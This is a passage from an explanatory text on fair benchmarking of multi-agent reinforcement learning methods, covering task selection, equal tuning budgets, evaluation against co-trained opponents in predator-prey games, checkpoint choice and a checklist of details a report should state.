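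They also showed that the choice of tasks can change the result of a comparison. Using the original data from 14 StarCraft maps, they confirmed that QMIX beat an older method, VDN, but the difference disappeared with a plausible selection of six of those maps. An experimenter should therefore fix the list of team sizes and speeds before seeing any results.

They recommend publishing the code, the settings and the procedure for choosing them. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still finds inconsistent baselines and high variance between implementations. It calls BenchMARL, which runs different methods on the same task in one pipeline, an important step.

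Methods that share the same software may still be tuned unequally. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method, with three runs each, and keeps the best. Even if all 20 are equally good, the winner's average will exceed the true one by about 1.1 standard deviations between runs, through selection alone. A baseline run once with its published settings has no such advantage. Each method should get the same number of trial settings and runs per setting, and the final comparison should use new seeds.

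### When the opponent learns too

These recommendations come from research in which a single return measures a method's performance. With co-trained opponents, each run produces two policies and one score that depends on the strength of both, so the spread between runs can mislead. Suppose that predator strength and prey strength each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 touches, and that strong predators usually train beside strong prey, with a correlation of 0.9. The two effects nearly cancel, so scores against training partners have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 touches. A paper could present that small spread as proof of stable training, even though the predators differ greatly. Testing the predators from all runs against the same set of opponents would reveal these differences.

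Tuning on training scores has a similar flaw, because it rewards settings that produce weak prey. Both roles need tuning, and an experimenter can instead tune them against a separate set of opponents that is kept out of the final test.

The choice of which saved policy to test also affects the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues found that much of some methods' apparent improvement came from reporting their best score during training instead of their final score. In a chase, a predator's best score may also reflect weak prey, so the experimenter should either decide in advance to test the last policy or choose one using opponents that are not used in the final test.

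### What a report must state

- **Environment version:** the package and its version, the full name of the game, the episode length, the type of actions and any option that differs from the default.
- **Roles:** which side each name refers to, especially "agent" and "adversary".
- **Counts:** the numbers of predators, prey and obstacles, and the size of the area.
- **Speeds:** the top speed and acceleration of each side.
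- **Opponents:** what controlled them in training and in the test, how many separate runs they came from, and where to get their code or weights.
- **Measure:** whether the score is a return, contact frames or the share of episodes with a catch, whether it is per predator or for the whole team, and how it treats episodes without a catch.
- **Training:** the number of steps for each side, the number of settings tried for each method, and the rule for choosing which saved policy to test.
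- **Runs:** the number per method, the score of every run and the number that failed.
- **Episodes:** the number per pairing, and whether all policies started from the same positions.
- **Intervals:** the confidence level, the method of calculation, and whether the interval covers variation between runs or only between episodes. A "±" needs a label, because with three runs a standard deviation is 1.7 times as large as a standard error.
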